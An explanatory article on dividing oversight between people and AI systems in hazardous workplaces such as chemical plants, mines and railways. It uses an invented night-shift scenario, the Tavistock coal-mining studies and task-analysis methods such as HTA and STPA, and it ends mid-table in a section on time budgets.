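# Dividing oversight between people and AI in hazardous workplaces

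## What oversight means in a hazardous workplace

Oversight means monitoring a process or system for risk and intervening when necessary. It is a large part of the job in a nuclear power station, a chemical works, a railway or a mine, because an ordinary fault can lead to a fire, a toxic release or a collision if left uncorrected. Operators, engineers and managers do much of this work. Automatic controllers and protective devices also do a good deal of it, and artificial intelligence (AI) is now a candidate for some of the work people still do.

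Monitoring means checking behaviour or outputs against a standard to notice when something is wrong. Intervention is any action that corrects, stops, overrides or escalates. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, also define human oversight as a combination of monitoring and intervention. They add that oversight is deliberate, meaning that an organisation has to give someone the role and train them for it. In their account, intervention requires enough understanding to recognise that something must happen and enough control to make it happen. An overseer who has the understanding but not the control carries responsibility for harm they cannot prevent.

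Gaube and colleagues write about people overseeing AI, but machines can also monitor and intervene. An automatic trip is a protective function that brings the process to a safe state, without a human decision, when a measurement crosses a set limit. It typically monitors one quantity and can intervene in only one way.

### A night shift, and the six parts of oversight

The scene below is invented. Its plant resembles the simulated one that Vyas and Mercangöz built at Imperial College London to test AI agents (*OperAItor*, 2026).

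A distillation column is separating acetone from isopropanol. Vapour rises to the top, where a water-cooled condenser turns it back into liquid. The flow of cooling water starts to weaken, less vapour condenses, and the pressure at the top of the column begins to climb. An AI monitor flags the pattern before any alarm sounds and recommends cutting the feed. The control room operator is not convinced, because the cooling-water valve reads fully open, so she radios a field operator to check the pump. He walks past hot pipework in a vest that measures his pulse and temperature. A second AI system estimates his heat stress and will warn the shift manager if it gets too high. If the pressure in the column reaches a set limit, a high-pressure trip will shut the column down regardless of what anyone has decided.

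Oversight in this scene has six parts.

| Part | What it involves | On the night shift |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Measuring the state of the process | Pressure, flow and valve readings; the field operator's eyes and ears |
| Detecting | Noticing a departure from the expected state | The AI monitor flags the pressure trend |
| Diagnosing | Working out the cause | A failing pump, a fouled condenser or a faulty instrument? |
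| Deciding | Choosing a response, which may be to wait | Cut the feed, start the standby pump or shut down |
| Acting | Carrying out the choice | The operator starts the standby pump |
| Recovering | Returning to stable running and clearing up after the intervention | Restore the feed, repair the pump, reset anything that tripped |

Researchers and regulators divide the work into slightly different steps. Gaube and colleagues describe a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) method for analysing human error in nuclear plants, breaks a human action into detection, understanding, decisionmaking, action execution and coordination between teams. Sensing should be a separate step because a false reading undermines every step after it. Recovering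 should be separate too, because an intervention often leaves work that may fall to someone other than whoever intervened.

### Why high-hazard work is different

Serious events in these workplaces are rare, which makes them hard to detect. Suppose one operating hour in 10,000 contains a real fault, and a detector catches every real fault but also raises a false alarm in 1% of the healthy hours. Over 10,000 hours the operator gets about 100 false alarms and one true one. Nearly all the alarms are false, even though the detector is right about 99% of healthy hours. In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (December 2025), the American and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, tell plant owners to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones before they rely on an AI system. (Operational technology is the hardware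 and software that runs physical equipment.) The agencies warn that erroneous alarms add to operators' mental load and can lead to further human error.

Operators also have little time. Vyas and Mercangöz describe the operator's task as interpreting the alarms, finding the likely cause, weighing the options and acting, all before the process reaches a protective shutdown. Without intervention, 18 of the 20 fault scenarios they simulated ended in a plant stop. In four scenarios with loss of condenser cooling, no single supervisory action they evaluated would have saved the run. An operator facing such a fault could spend her few minutes looking for a fix that does not exist.

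Nobody can see inside the column, so the operator infers its state from instruments, which may be wrong or contradict one another. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) observed in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a US National Research Council workshop report on conventional automation, that a human supervisor cannot be aware of everything happening in a complex system at once. They added that separating levels of control is efficient in normal conditions but makes it very hard to assess the system's state in abnormal ones.

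Finally, protection comes in layers. In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant, eight control loops hold temperatures, pressures and levels near their targets, 22 alarms call for attention, and 11 safety functions, independent of the control loops, can trip equipment (shut it down automatically). Alhazmi (2026), of the chemical company SABIC, points out in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* that the control layers all assume the process is operating within its design envelope. Outside it, the automatic response amounts to alarms and trips. The control room operator must handle everything between the first alarm and the trip, often with incomplete and inconsistent measurements.

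Driverless metro lines can work roughly by stopping early and often, because a stopped train is usually safe. Frequent safety shutdowns, or trips, are harder to justify at a chemical plant, Alhazmi argues, because each one loses production and also puts the plant through stopping and restarting, when process-safety incidents are concentrated. The trip therefore has to remain a last resort, and a person or an automated system has to deal with problems before it is needed.

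### The overseers and the three arrangements

The control room operator watches displays and alarms, changes targets and starts or stops equipment. The field operator can go to the pump and hear that a bearing is failing. An engineer can do little about a problem in the column at two in the morning, but can study months of records and then change an alarm limit, a control scheme or an AI model. A manager decides how many people are on shift and how hard the plant runs. An AI system may only advise, or it may have authority to act, and the automatic trip acts without human approval. Gaube and colleagues note that these are roles and that one person can hold several. They also distinguish real-time oversight from the slower kind that engineers and compliance staff do.

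Oversight on the night shift takes three forms. In one, a person oversees AI. The operator does this when weighing the AI monitor's recommendation and sending someone to check it, and the engineer does it when reviewing the monitor's record at the end of the month.

The monitor itself is an example of AI overseeing both the process and the conventional controllers that run it. Designers choose how much it may do. Alhazmi placed a language model above the control loops of a simulated chemical plant and let it adjust targets within validated limits, switch on protective components that engineers had prepared, run audited procedures, do nothing, or begin an orderly shutdown. The model could not move a valve directly.

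The vest is a case of AI overseeing a person. Dempsey, Kocher and colleagues (2018), in *Emerging Ergonomics Issues and Opportunities in Mining*, surveyed sensors that measure miners' pulse, breathing and body temperature, positioning devices that warn of dangerous areas, and algorithms that estimate fatigue, heat stress or the risk of a fall. Most research on wearable sensors had then been done in homes and laboratories, and they wanted the devices tested for accuracy and durability in real mines. They reported that occupational safety professionals named privacy as their main concern about these devices.

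These arrangements are worth distinguishing, even though all of them may run at once in the same room. The operator can check the monitor's assessment of the column against a pressure gauge. But if the second system misjudges the field operator, the shift manager may have to choose between the system's number and the man's own report that he feels fine.

### Supervisory control, situation awareness and handover

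Supervisory control is work in which a person sets goals for an automated controller, watches it and takes over when needed. Sheridan and Hennessy trace the term to its resemblance to managing staff, where a supervisor gives general directions and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results. In the strict sense, the computer measures the process, acts on it and measures again by itself, with only occasional adjustment from the person. In the looser sense, it may just condense data for a display or expand a command into detailed steps, without checking the result. The operator may be unable to tell which is happening, because in both cases she sees the process and acts on it through the computer.

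Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from what happened. Sheridan's short essay *Automation* lists six, with the diagnosis of problems as a separate step before intervention. Sheridan and Hennessy's example from nuclear power, which reflects the conventional automation of 1984, shows how the work can be divided. Electronic logic triggers the main safeguards when conditions become extreme. The human supervisor then takes the follow-up actions, and handles less threatening failures entirely.

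To supervise in this way, a person needs situation awareness, which is knowing the current state of the process, what that state means and what is likely to happen next. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses the psychologist Mica Endsley's 1988 definition, which calls these three levels perception, comprehension and projection. The operator on the night shift perceives that the pressure is rising, understands that vapour is failing to condense, and expects a trip in perhaps ten minutes if nothing changes. A display full of accurate numbers gives her the first level but may do little for the other two. *An Eye Tracking Based Framework for Safety Improvement of Offshore Operations* applies the same levels to offshore process control, where poor awareness can slow the identification of a problem, its diagnosis and the search for a solution.

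A handover is the transfer of control between automation and a person, in either direction. Gaube and colleagues are mainly concerned with cases where a person takes over because the AI has failed or reached the edge of its competence, and they argue that the person needs adequate situation awareness to do this safely. Suppose the monitor had authority over the feed and had been quietly reducing it for an hour to hold the pressure down. When it cannot reduce the feed any further and hands over, the operator receives a column close to its limit, with the easiest remedy already used up. She also has to work out what the machine has been doing. Lisanne Bainbridge identified the underlying division of work in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", where designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the abnormal ones to people.

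### Conventional automation and AI

Conventional automation follows logic that engineers wrote, such as closing a valve when the pressure exceeds a set value. Another engineer can read the logic, test its conditions and expect the same result next year, provided the instruments still work and nobody has changed the program. CISA and ASD's ACSC count some of this automation as AI in a broad sense, including the ladder logic that runs many industrial controllers. For oversight, it is more useful to distinguish written logic from learned behaviour.

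A machine-learned system derives its behaviour from data. The night-shift monitor, for example, learned from months of readings to treat certain patterns as normal. No engineer wrote those patterns down, so there is no complete list to check, and the monitor may respond badly to a condition that was not in its training data. It can also lose accuracy over time as it receives data unlike its training data. CISA and ASD's ACSC call this drift and name changes to the production process as one cause, so a new feedstock might be enough to produce it. An engineer who compares hundreds of recommendations with what happened afterwards is more likely to notice such a slow decline than the control room operator, who sees one recommendation at a time.

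A technician can usually trace a trip that fires wrongly back to a limit or a faulty instrument, but may have no way to trace a learned model's wrong answer. The agencies warn that this opacity makes errors harder to diagnose and can lengthen recovery. They consider it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for industrial plant. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), written forty years after Bainbridge, also counts the difficulty of understanding AI and its limitations among the new problems for the people who work with it.

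Language-model assistants are machine-learned systems that read and produce ordinary text. They can give different answers to the same question, because developers usually build in some randomness, and they can produce statements that are plausible but false. An AI agent can start actions as well as describe them. The agencies advise that language models in industrial plant "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

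Two simulations from 2026 qualify that advice. In Alhazmi's experiment, a language model kept the plant within its hard limits in all 39 episodes, while the plant tripped in 15 under basic control alone. But a program checked every proposal the model made, and a scripted table of rules with the same information and checks also kept the plant within limits. The model was better at diagnosis, naming the right cause in all 15 safety-critical episodes, while the rule table did so in only 2. Vyas and Mercangöz compared ways of checking the actions a language model proposes. With a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, fixed admissibility rules cut the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios from 13 to 7, while there were 15 with a language model as judge. Fixed logic can therefore oversee AI as well as be overseen by it, and for that model it worked much better than the judge. Neither experiment involved a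 real plant or a human operator.

In the invented night shift, an AI monitor handles detection, an operator makes the decision, and a trip has final control. Other divisions of the work are possible, and some would be safer. For each of the six parts, a design team has to decide who should do it, with what authority and under what conditions.

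## Planning the social and the technical change together

Sociotechnical design means designing jobs, organisation and technology as one work system. Many project teams choose the technology first and let it determine the jobs. The argument against this began with machinery in British coal mines around 1950.

### What mechanisation did to the miners' groups

In 1949 Britain's newly nationalised coal industry was mechanising, but productivity was not keeping pace. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls that men were leaving the pits in large numbers and that absence among those who stayed averaged 20%. Eric Trist worked at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London with Ken Bamforth, a former miner. Their 1951 paper, *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting*, described how the new method had broken up the miners'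 working groups.

Before mechanisation, small groups dug coal by hand from short faces. Each group was responsible for the whole cycle of work and largely ran itself. Grote, Waefler and colleagues, in *The Theoretical Rationale of the STSD Tool*, add that the men had several skills each and that their pay depended on the total coal all three shifts dug from their part of the seam. A man who found a badly set prop could reset it and had a financial reason to do so.

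The longwall method worked one long face instead and spread the cycle over three shifts. Men on one shift undercut the coal by machine and blasted it loose, men on the next shovelled it onto a conveyor, and the last shift moved the conveyor forward and extended the tunnels. Each man now had a single task, and coordination became the supervisors' job. When something went wrong in one task, the men doing the next had neither the skills nor the incentive to sort it out directly with the men who had done it. Grote and colleagues give this as the main cause of the lost productivity.

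In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwall faces in neighbouring pits that used the same cutting technology. On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with its own task and pay. On the other, the miners had found another way to work, which they called composite. The 41 men there formed one group, shared a single payment equally, rotated between tasks and shifts, and went on to the next task when they finished their own.

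| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Face time spent on work outside the main cycle | 32% | Under 1% |
| Cycles running late at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Shifts lost to absence, all causes | 20% | 8.2% |
| Shifts lost to accidents | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Output per man-shift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

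The conventional groups made work for one another. The company paid cuttermen by the yard, so they lost no pay by leaving coal behind for the fillers to dig out. Work outside the cycle took up 32% of the time at the coal face, and jobs that one group had created for another accounted for 25 of those 32 percentage points.

The composite face did about 50% better on raw output, but only about 22% better once the researchers allowed for differences between the two seams and for the conventional pit's poorer haulage. They compared only one face of each kind, and they expected the best conventional faces to beat the weaker composite ones. Pay also differed, so the comparison can't separate the effect of teamwork from that of a shared wage.

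Trist and colleagues also compared two composite faces in the same pit, with the same equipment and pay agreement. The men on one face mostly kept to a single task, while those on the other rotated between tasks and extracted 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal. When the work became heavier, one-day absences doubled among the men with fixed tasks and barely changed among those who rotated. How the men divided the work therefore seems to have mattered even under the same pay agreement, though its effect on output was small.

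The supervisors' work changed too. On the conventional face, they spent much of their time bargaining over a price list with 170 items. The composite face's list had seven, and its supervisors could give more attention to safety and to what the face would need next. This may be the most useful finding for oversight, because a supervisor who is busy fixing problems in the current cycle has little time to look for future hazards.

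### Joint optimisation and control near the source

Both kinds of face used the same machines, so managers and miners had a choice about how to organise the work. Joint optimisation means choosing the social and technical parts together so that they work well with each other, without fixing one first. Fred Emery, a colleague of Trist's, gave the idea this name in the 1960s, during a Norwegian project on industrial democracy. He reasoned that output depends on people and equipment together, so perfecting either one alone can make the whole system perform worse.

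Suppose a supplier retunes an AI monitor to catch 99% of faults instead of 95%, but it now raises four times as many alerts. The monitor is better at detecting faults, but if one operator has to check every alert, she may start to skim them, and the plant could end up catching fewer faults than before. A less sensitive monitor with a second person to check its alerts might do better.

The coal studies also produced the rule that variances, the disturbances a work system has to handle, should be controlled as close as possible to where they start. On the conventional face, a bad cut on one shift made extra work for the next. The lowest official responsible for the whole cycle was three ranks above the face, too far away to correct the problem at once. The composite team could correct it themselves. Trist generalises from this that a group can usually control more variances than the same individuals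 can when each answers separately to a supervisor.

People near the source of a problem need the skills to act on it. At Shell's petrochemical plant in Sarnia, Ontario, operators could learn all the process jobs and a service job such as instrumentation, laboratory work or maintenance. An operator who has worked on instruments is better placed to suspect a false reading.

The Tavistock group studied chemical plants and power stations around 1960 and found that automation had already moved workers outside the process. Their job was to monitor, interpret and adjust, usually together with others, to keep a complex system steady. The automation was conventional, and control room operators still do similar work today. The rule about variances needs a limit in such plants. A shift team can correct a falling cooling-water flow, but it should not be free to change the trip point that protects it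 from its own mistakes.

### Principles as questions

Albert Cherns compiled these lessons into a set of design principles in 1976 and revised them in 1987. Chris Clegg published a longer set in 2000. *Designing Socio-Technical Systems* (McKay, Davis and colleagues, 2020) builds a design process around Clegg's seven general principles. The table lists the principles from Cherns and Clegg that bear most directly on oversight, each with a question it raises for an AI project.

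| Principle | What it requires | Question for the project |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal critical specification (Cherns) | Prescribe no more of the working method than safety, cost and similar constraints demand | Which steps must the software enforce, and which can the shift settle for itself? |
| Variance control (Cherns) | Correct a disturbance as near as possible to its origin | Can the person at the pump act on the warning, or does it have to go up to a manager and back? |
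| Information flow (Cherns) | Send information first to the people who will act on it | Who sees the alert first: the operator, the manager or the supplier? |
| Power and authority (Cherns) | Give people the resources and authority that their responsibilities call for | Can the operator who answers for the column overrule the monitor? |
| Incompletion (Cherns) | Treat the design as unfinished | Who can change an alert threshold in month six, and who pays for it? |
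| Design is systemic (Clegg) | Consider social and technical aspects equally throughout | What will the monitor change for maintenance, training and the next shift? |
| Design involves choices (Clegg) | Compare real alternatives | Which other division of the work did the team consider, and why did they reject it? |
| Design is contingent (Clegg) | Accept that no single solution is best everywhere | What about this plant could defeat a design that worked at another? |

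Some of these principles conflict. A strict reading of minimal critical specification would let each shift develop its own way of responding to an alert, which would make it harder for the next shift to know what has happened. The team has to decide where consistency matters for safety. It should probably set the order of the first three actions after loss of cooling in advance, but it can probably let each shift choose who walks out to the pump.

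### From variances to an allocation

To know where to start, a team needs a procedure as well as principles. At the Hunsfoss paper and pulp mill in Norway, from 1964, a group of workers, technicians and supervisors diagnosed what was going wrong in their own part of the mill. Trist sets out the procedure in nine steps. The group first scans the whole department, both technical and social. They list the unit operations, the points where the material changes state, and then look for the key variances and the links between them. Next they draw up a table of variance control, which records how far workers, supervisors and managers control each variance. They ask people how they see their own roles. Then they look at maintenance, suppliers and users, and the company's policies and plans. Finally, they go back over any of this as often as necessary and propose a design.

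In the distillation column from the night shift, condensation is a unit operation and a falling cooling-water flow is a key variance. The fall starts at the pump, but control-room operators notice it later, as rising pressure. Writing down that gap helps the team see several ways to close it. They could fit a flow alarm at the pump, add the pump to the field operator's round, or buy an AI monitor that detects the pattern early, though the monitor may not be the best option.

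The AI model also introduces variances. If a new feedstock makes the model less accurate, the problem starts in the purchasing department, shows up as odd advice in the control room and needs an engineer to correct it. Somebody has to tell the engineer that the feedstock has changed, and the variance table can show whether anyone does.

Trist counts a variance as key if it significantly affects production and also operating or social costs. In hazardous work, a failure that occurs once in twenty years might hardly register on either measure, so the team should also judge each variance by its worst credible consequence.

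Waterson, Older Gray and Clegg published a method in 2002 for the decision that comes next, which is who or what should do each task. They include allocation among people as well as allocation between people and machines, and they put the people first. A team redesigning the night shift could follow their stages like this:

1. Decide how to organise the work system as a whole. Do the control room, the field operators and the engineers stay in separate groups, or does one team cover the column and rotate between the posts?
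2. Allocate tasks among people. Someone has to receive a warning, someone has to check it at the pump, and someone has to review a month of warnings for signs of decline.
3. Allocate tasks between people and machines. The team can now decide whether software should detect the pressure pattern, and whether it should only advise or also cut the feed.

The system's future users compare options against criteria for the design of jobs, organisation and technology. The order of the stages matters because a team that starts with the third may assign detection to the software and ask who has time to check it only after the staffing plan has been approved. If the team followed the published order, it would already know that one field operator covers the whole site at night and takes ten minutes to reach the pump.

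Waterson, Older Gray and Clegg illustrated the method with a workshop on part of a naval command and control system. Their early evaluation relied on the participants' opinions of the method, which are reasonable evidence that people can use it but very little evidence that it leads to safer designs.

### Allocation begins with whoever commissions the system

Before a designer considers whether a person or a machine should detect a fault, someone else may have already decided. A sponsor who justifies an AI monitor by removing one operator from each shift has allocated that operator's work, even if the business case doesn't mention it. *Function allocation in complex systems* (Challenger, Clegg and Shepherd, 2013) therefore argues that allocation concerns everyone who commissions, sponsors, designs, implements or uses a system. It recommends that allocation be an explicit stage early in the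 project, that end users take part, and that participants argue from evidence, discuss the options in terms of risk and work through scenarios.

Talking about risk is practical because a director who may not care about the theory of job design can still understand that one operator will be checking the monitor's warnings and starting the standby pump at the same moment. When risk isn't discussed, according to McKay and colleagues, experts tend to allocate tasks implicitly, based on their own assumptions, and to treat technology as the answer to whatever the problem is. Afterwards it can be hard to find out who decided what, or to undo those decisions.

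When a project comes under pressure, early planning of the social side can look optional and get dropped. Trist describes how the British steel company Richard Thomas and Baldwins planned the most modern steelworks in Europe and invited the Tavistock researchers to help work out new roles for it. Managers, foremen, key operators and shop stewards were to meet in a series of workshops. But the ground turned out to be marshy, construction ran late and costs rose, and the workshops never took place. The company hurriedly put together an organisation and brought back the old roles, with severe consequences, according to Trist. A company can protect the social planning by holding back the contract until that planning is done.

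### What to settle before the contract, and what to leave open

The manager who will own the system should form a group like the one at Hunsfoss before the business case goes for approval. It needs control room and field operators from more than one shift, a maintenance technician, a supervisor, process safety and control engineers, someone from purchasing and a worker representative. The sponsor should tell the group which risk the project is meant to reduce and which savings it assumes. If the savings depend on a smaller night shift, the sponsor should say so then, while the group can still test whether a smaller shift could cope.

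The group carries out the variance analysis and compares several allocations in the same scenarios. These could include an AI monitor that only advises, a monitor with limited authority over the feed, and better conventional instruments with no AI. The scenarios should include at least one in which the monitor gives wrong advice and one in which it is out of service.

Before procurement, planners settle whatever would be dangerous or expensive to change later, including the functions the AI may not perform, the independence of the automatic trip, the evidence an alert must display, the plant's access to the system's records and the hours set aside for training. These go into the tender as requirements, alongside accuracy and price. Other choices can stay open until people have used the system for a while, such as who makes the first check, how operators rotate, how the display groups alerts,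 and where thresholds sit within limits approved by the safety engineer. A contract that charges for every threshold change discourages the plant from making those changes, even if the design allows them.

Operators and worker representatives also need a way to change the technical specification before the screens are finished. The company could let them file a change request against any requirement, oblige the system's owner to answer in writing, and delay the tender until every request has an answer. A trial on recorded plant data, with operators from several shifts, would help them raise specific objections before the company signs a contract. Requests that affect a safety limit would still have to pass the plant's normal engineering review.

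A seat on a committee isn't enough by itself. When Emery and the Norwegian researcher Einar Thorsrud studied companies with workers' directors on the board, they found that people valued the directors as a form of democratic control, but that the directors had no effect on performance or on the alienation of shop-floor workers. They proposed adding direct participation, in which workers take part in decisions about work at their own level. In an AI project, that means involving the people who will receive the alerts as well as their representative.

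### Organisational practice once the system is running

Cherns's principle of incompletion matters more for a system whose accuracy can drift. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, looks at how organisations arrange the work around predictive maintenance, which uses sensor data to anticipate equipment failures. He aims to keep "the organization in the loop", which involves more than having one person approve an output.

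One of his two cases is a chassis manufacturing division of a German car maker, with about 1,500 employees. The warnings there first came from rules that staff had written from experience, and the project then sought to replace the rule-writing with machine learning. The early difficulties therefore came from conventional software. It raised many false alarms, and each one sent the plant operator out to inspect a machine. Operators coped by collecting warnings and deciding which were urgent. When a warning proved unfounded, or a machine broke down without one, operators and specialists worked out why and considered changing the rules.

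The operators batched the warnings, which nobody had planned for. It was a sensible way to handle too many of them, and in a chassis plant a late inspection mostly causes downtime. In a chemical plant, the same habit could use up the few minutes before an automatic shutdown. A design team needs to find out about such habits during the trial and then either reduce the alerts or add people.

The other case, which does involve AI, is a pump manufacturer that monitors equipment at its customers' sites using both fixed thresholds and a machine-learned detector of unusual patterns. Its service team combines technicians who know pumps with data analysts who know the model. Weekly meetings help refine the tool, and the analysts pass on what the technicians have learned to the developers. This applies variance control to the model itself, because the person who discovers that a warning was wrong is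 only a step or two from someone who can change the software.

Relying on a supplier's analysts also extends the work system across two companies. Herrmann cites a 2025 framework by Xu and Gao, who argue that looking at a single organisation is no longer enough, because systems of people and AI connect across company boundaries. The plant should agree with its supplier in advance who will answer calls at night.

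Herrmann describes two strategies for imperfect AI. A company can use only systems of proven reliability, or it can accept less reliable ones and make up for their weaknesses with strict human oversight. He sees the second as a way to keep people's knowledge and skills in use. The second strategy is attractive in maintenance, where there is often time to inspect. It is much riskier for a fast-moving process fault, since the same few operators would have to compensate for the AI and deal with the fault at the same time.

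Herrmann's evidence is also narrow. The car maker's case draws on company documents and four in-depth interviews, and he presents the cases as possible variations, not best practice. The cases show in some detail how people adapt their work to warnings, but they do not measure whether any arrangement prevents more failures.

### How well the approach stands up

Grote and colleagues report that one frequent criticism of sociotechnical design is that its practitioners are so attached to self-regulating teams that they aren't open to other solutions. This leaves the people taking part in the design with little to decide, which, according to the criticism, defeats the purpose of involving them.

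Grote and colleagues combined two methods in a single design tool. KOMPASS, a Swiss method for analysing and designing automated work, gives participants criteria to apply and leaves the solution to them. Integral Organizational Renewal, a Dutch method, relies on full participation by everyone the design affects.

The reply is only partly convincing. Grote and colleagues acknowledge that the Dutch method typically produces a flat organisation of self-managed teams, and that both methods lead to designs that favour autonomy. A plant with only a few specialists and faults that develop very quickly might do better with a strong central control room, and its design group should be free to recommend one.

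The other criticism is that practitioners talk about joint optimisation but fit the organisation to technology already chosen. The replies to this criticism are stronger. KOMPASS includes criteria for dividing tasks between people and machines, and these lead to technical requirements. The Dutch method redesigns the flow of work and its control before addressing information systems and process technology.

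The coal comparisons involved the same technology on both faces, so they can't settle whether choosing the technology and the organisation together works better. They support only the weaker claim that organisation matters once the machines are in place. Walker (2008), in *A Review of Sociotechnical Systems Theory*, warned that loose use could reduce "sociotechnical" to a buzzword. A fair test of an AI project is whether anyone can name a technical requirement that the sociotechnical analysis changed.

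Work teams have not always lasted, even when they produced good results. Trist's research centre studied a very large organisation that had set up 90 work teams over ten years, and found two still running. Trist blames layoffs and a lack of support from the wider organisation, especially after a team's founder left. He may be right, but he advocated such teams, and managers may instead have dropped them because they found them less useful than he did.

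For safety, the argument for planning the two changes together is stronger than the evidence. Kleiner, Hettinger and colleagues (2015), in *Sociotechnical attributes of safe and unsafe work systems*, count joint optimisation and regular access to workers' expertise among the priorities of safe design. They point out that a carefully designed component can still perform badly in the organisation that uses it. Waterson, Robertson and colleagues (2015), in *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science*, rated the available methods for workplace safety and described six case studies. They found weaknesses in how the methods deal with influences from outside the system and in how easy they are to use. A plant that adopts one of these methods can expect help in finding questions it would otherwise have missed, but will have to test the resulting design itself.

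## Listing the oversight functions and the time each allows

The variance table from the planning stage records what can go wrong and who controls it. Before dividing the work, the team also needs a list of the oversight functions, with the information each one requires and the minutes it allows. A function is a piece of work described without naming who or what will do it, such as "notice that cooling has failed". "Operator checks the flow display" is not a function in this sense, because it already assigns the work to the operator.

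The example used from here on is invented. A pump cools a heat-producing reaction in a chemical reactor by sending water through a coil inside the vessel. The pump fails. An operator can start a standby pump from the control room, or someone can walk to a hand valve that lets in water from an emergency main. Unless one of these actions restores cooling within 12 minutes, the reaction runs away and recovery is impossible.

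### Goals and subtasks

Hierarchical task analysis (HTA) breaks a goal into smaller goals. John Annett and his colleagues developed it in the 1960s to train process operators in the steel and petrochemical industries, whose work was becoming more mental than physical. Annett explains in *Hierarchical Task Analysis* (2003) that analysts start from goals because people doing complex work may reach the same goal by different routes. For each subtask, the analyst records the goal, the input that calls for action, the action and the feedback that confirms success. A plan then specifies when to do each subtask, which may mean following a fixed sequence, choosing between options or doing several subtasks at once.

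An analysis of the reactor might begin like this:

1. Notice that cooling has failed.
2. Find the cause.
3. Restore cooling, either by starting the standby pump (3.1) or by opening the hand valve (3.2).
4. Confirm that the temperature is falling.
5. Return to normal running.

The plan is to do 1, 2 and 3.1 in order, to try 3.2 if 3.1 fails, and then to do 4 and 5.

Writing down the feedback is useful here. After the standby pump starts, the flow recovers at once but the temperature may keep climbing for a while. An operator who watches only the temperature could conclude that the pump has failed and try something else. Annett notes that this kind of delayed feedback makes errors worse in process control.

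The analyst stops dividing a task when the probability of failure multiplied by the damage it would cause is acceptably low. A runaway reaction would cause so much damage that subtasks 1 to 3 deserve more detail even where failure is unlikely.

HTA can also help a team describe work precisely enough to consider using AI for it. Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans*, propose searching an HTA of railway traffic control for small, self-contained subtasks. "Select the best rerouting strategy" is a poor candidate because it combines several trade-offs. A better candidate is identifying which trains a disruption affects at a given place and time, because an engineer can name the inputs and rules. They have not yet built or tested a system this way.

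An HTA can still miss much of what makes oversight hard. Watching normal work reveals little about rare events, and the box labelled "find the cause" doesn't show why finding it sometimes takes nine minutes. Annett says analysts need separate models of the equipment and of the person's abilities. The method also takes skill. In one experiment he reports, students with some training did poorly even when they analysed painting a door or making a cup of tea. He adds that analysts rarely, if ever, report whether their recommendations worked.

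### The constraints on any actor

Cognitive work analysis grew out of accident research at Denmark's Risø laboratory. In the late 1960s, Jens Rasmussen examined 29 nuclear cases and 100 from air transport, and attributed about three quarters of the accidents to human error. According to Naikar's *Cognitive Work Analysis* (2011), these errors arose in unfamiliar situations that designers could not have anticipated. In nearly all of them, the workers could have coped if they had known the system's actual state.

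The method therefore describes the limits within which anyone must work, without prescribing what they do inside them. Naikar lists five sources of constraint: the physical and social setting, the activity required, the available strategies, the organisation of the work, and human abilities. For the reactor, one physical constraint is that cooling must remove heat at least as fast as the reaction produces it. This suggests a display that compares the two rates, which would help whatever had caused the failure. It also suggests asking whether another water supply could feed the coil, such as the fire main, which the HTA left out.

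A list of constraints contains no sequence of events, so the team can't time anything until it chooses a scenario. Naikar acknowledges that the method is hard to learn and do well, and that its uses beyond interface design lack empirical evaluation. Naikar and Elix (2016), in *Integrated System Design*, add that the method doesn't necessarily allow for workers changing who does what during an event. They propose an extension to address this but say it still needs validation.

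### Unsafe control actions and missing feedback

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method for accidents that can happen even when no component has broken. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The lander's legs produced false sensor signals as they unfolded, and these led its conventional software to shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

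The analyst first defines the losses and hazards to prevent, then draws the controllers, the commands they give and the feedback they receive. The next step is to ask how each command could be unsafe in a particular context. There are four possibilities, shown here for the command to start the standby pump:

- **Not given:** nobody starts the pump after cooling fails.
- **Given in the wrong context:** the operator starts it while the coil is leaking, and water enters the reactor.
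- **Given at the wrong time:** the operator starts it too late for cooling to return within 12 minutes.
- **Stopped too soon:** the operator turns it off while the reaction is still producing heat.

The analyst then looks for causes, including false beliefs and missing feedback. For example, a control room light may come on when the computer sends the start command, even if the pump doesn't turn, and the operator would then believe that cooling had returned. A flow reading from the coil could correct that belief, so the analyst adds it to the list of information needed. Leveson and Thomas apply the same four questions to people and machines, which makes it easy to add an AI monitor to the analysis. Their worked example, however, is a conventional aircraft braking system.

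The STPA handbook reports that STPA found every cause that older methods found, and more, in all the comparisons made. That report comes from people who teach the method, and a thorough list of possible causes still doesn't show which are likely. STPA assumes the worst case throughout. Its tables can include a command given too late, but the handbook's examples leave the time limit as "TBD seconds", to be filled in from elsewhere. The control diagram doesn't normally show physical distance either, so an analyst could easily miss the walk to the hand valve. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal way to build scenarios, partly because new practitioners can get stuck.

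A team with limited time could use HTA to write the rows of its function list, constraints to check what information each row needs, and STPA to work out the consequences of error. There is some support for combining methods. *Hierarchical task analysis vs. cognitive work analysis* (Salmon, Jenkins and colleagues, 2010) compared the first two on military mission-planning software and found that they gave very different but complementary results.

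### The twelve-minute budget

None of the three methods provides times, so the team has to estimate or measure them. In the invented reactor, detection takes 2 minutes, and diagnosis usually takes 4 minutes but sometimes 9. Starting the standby pump takes 1 minute. Opening the hand valve takes 7 minutes, including a 6-minute walk to reach it.

| Path | Detect | Diagnose | Walk | Act | Total | Margin |
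|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
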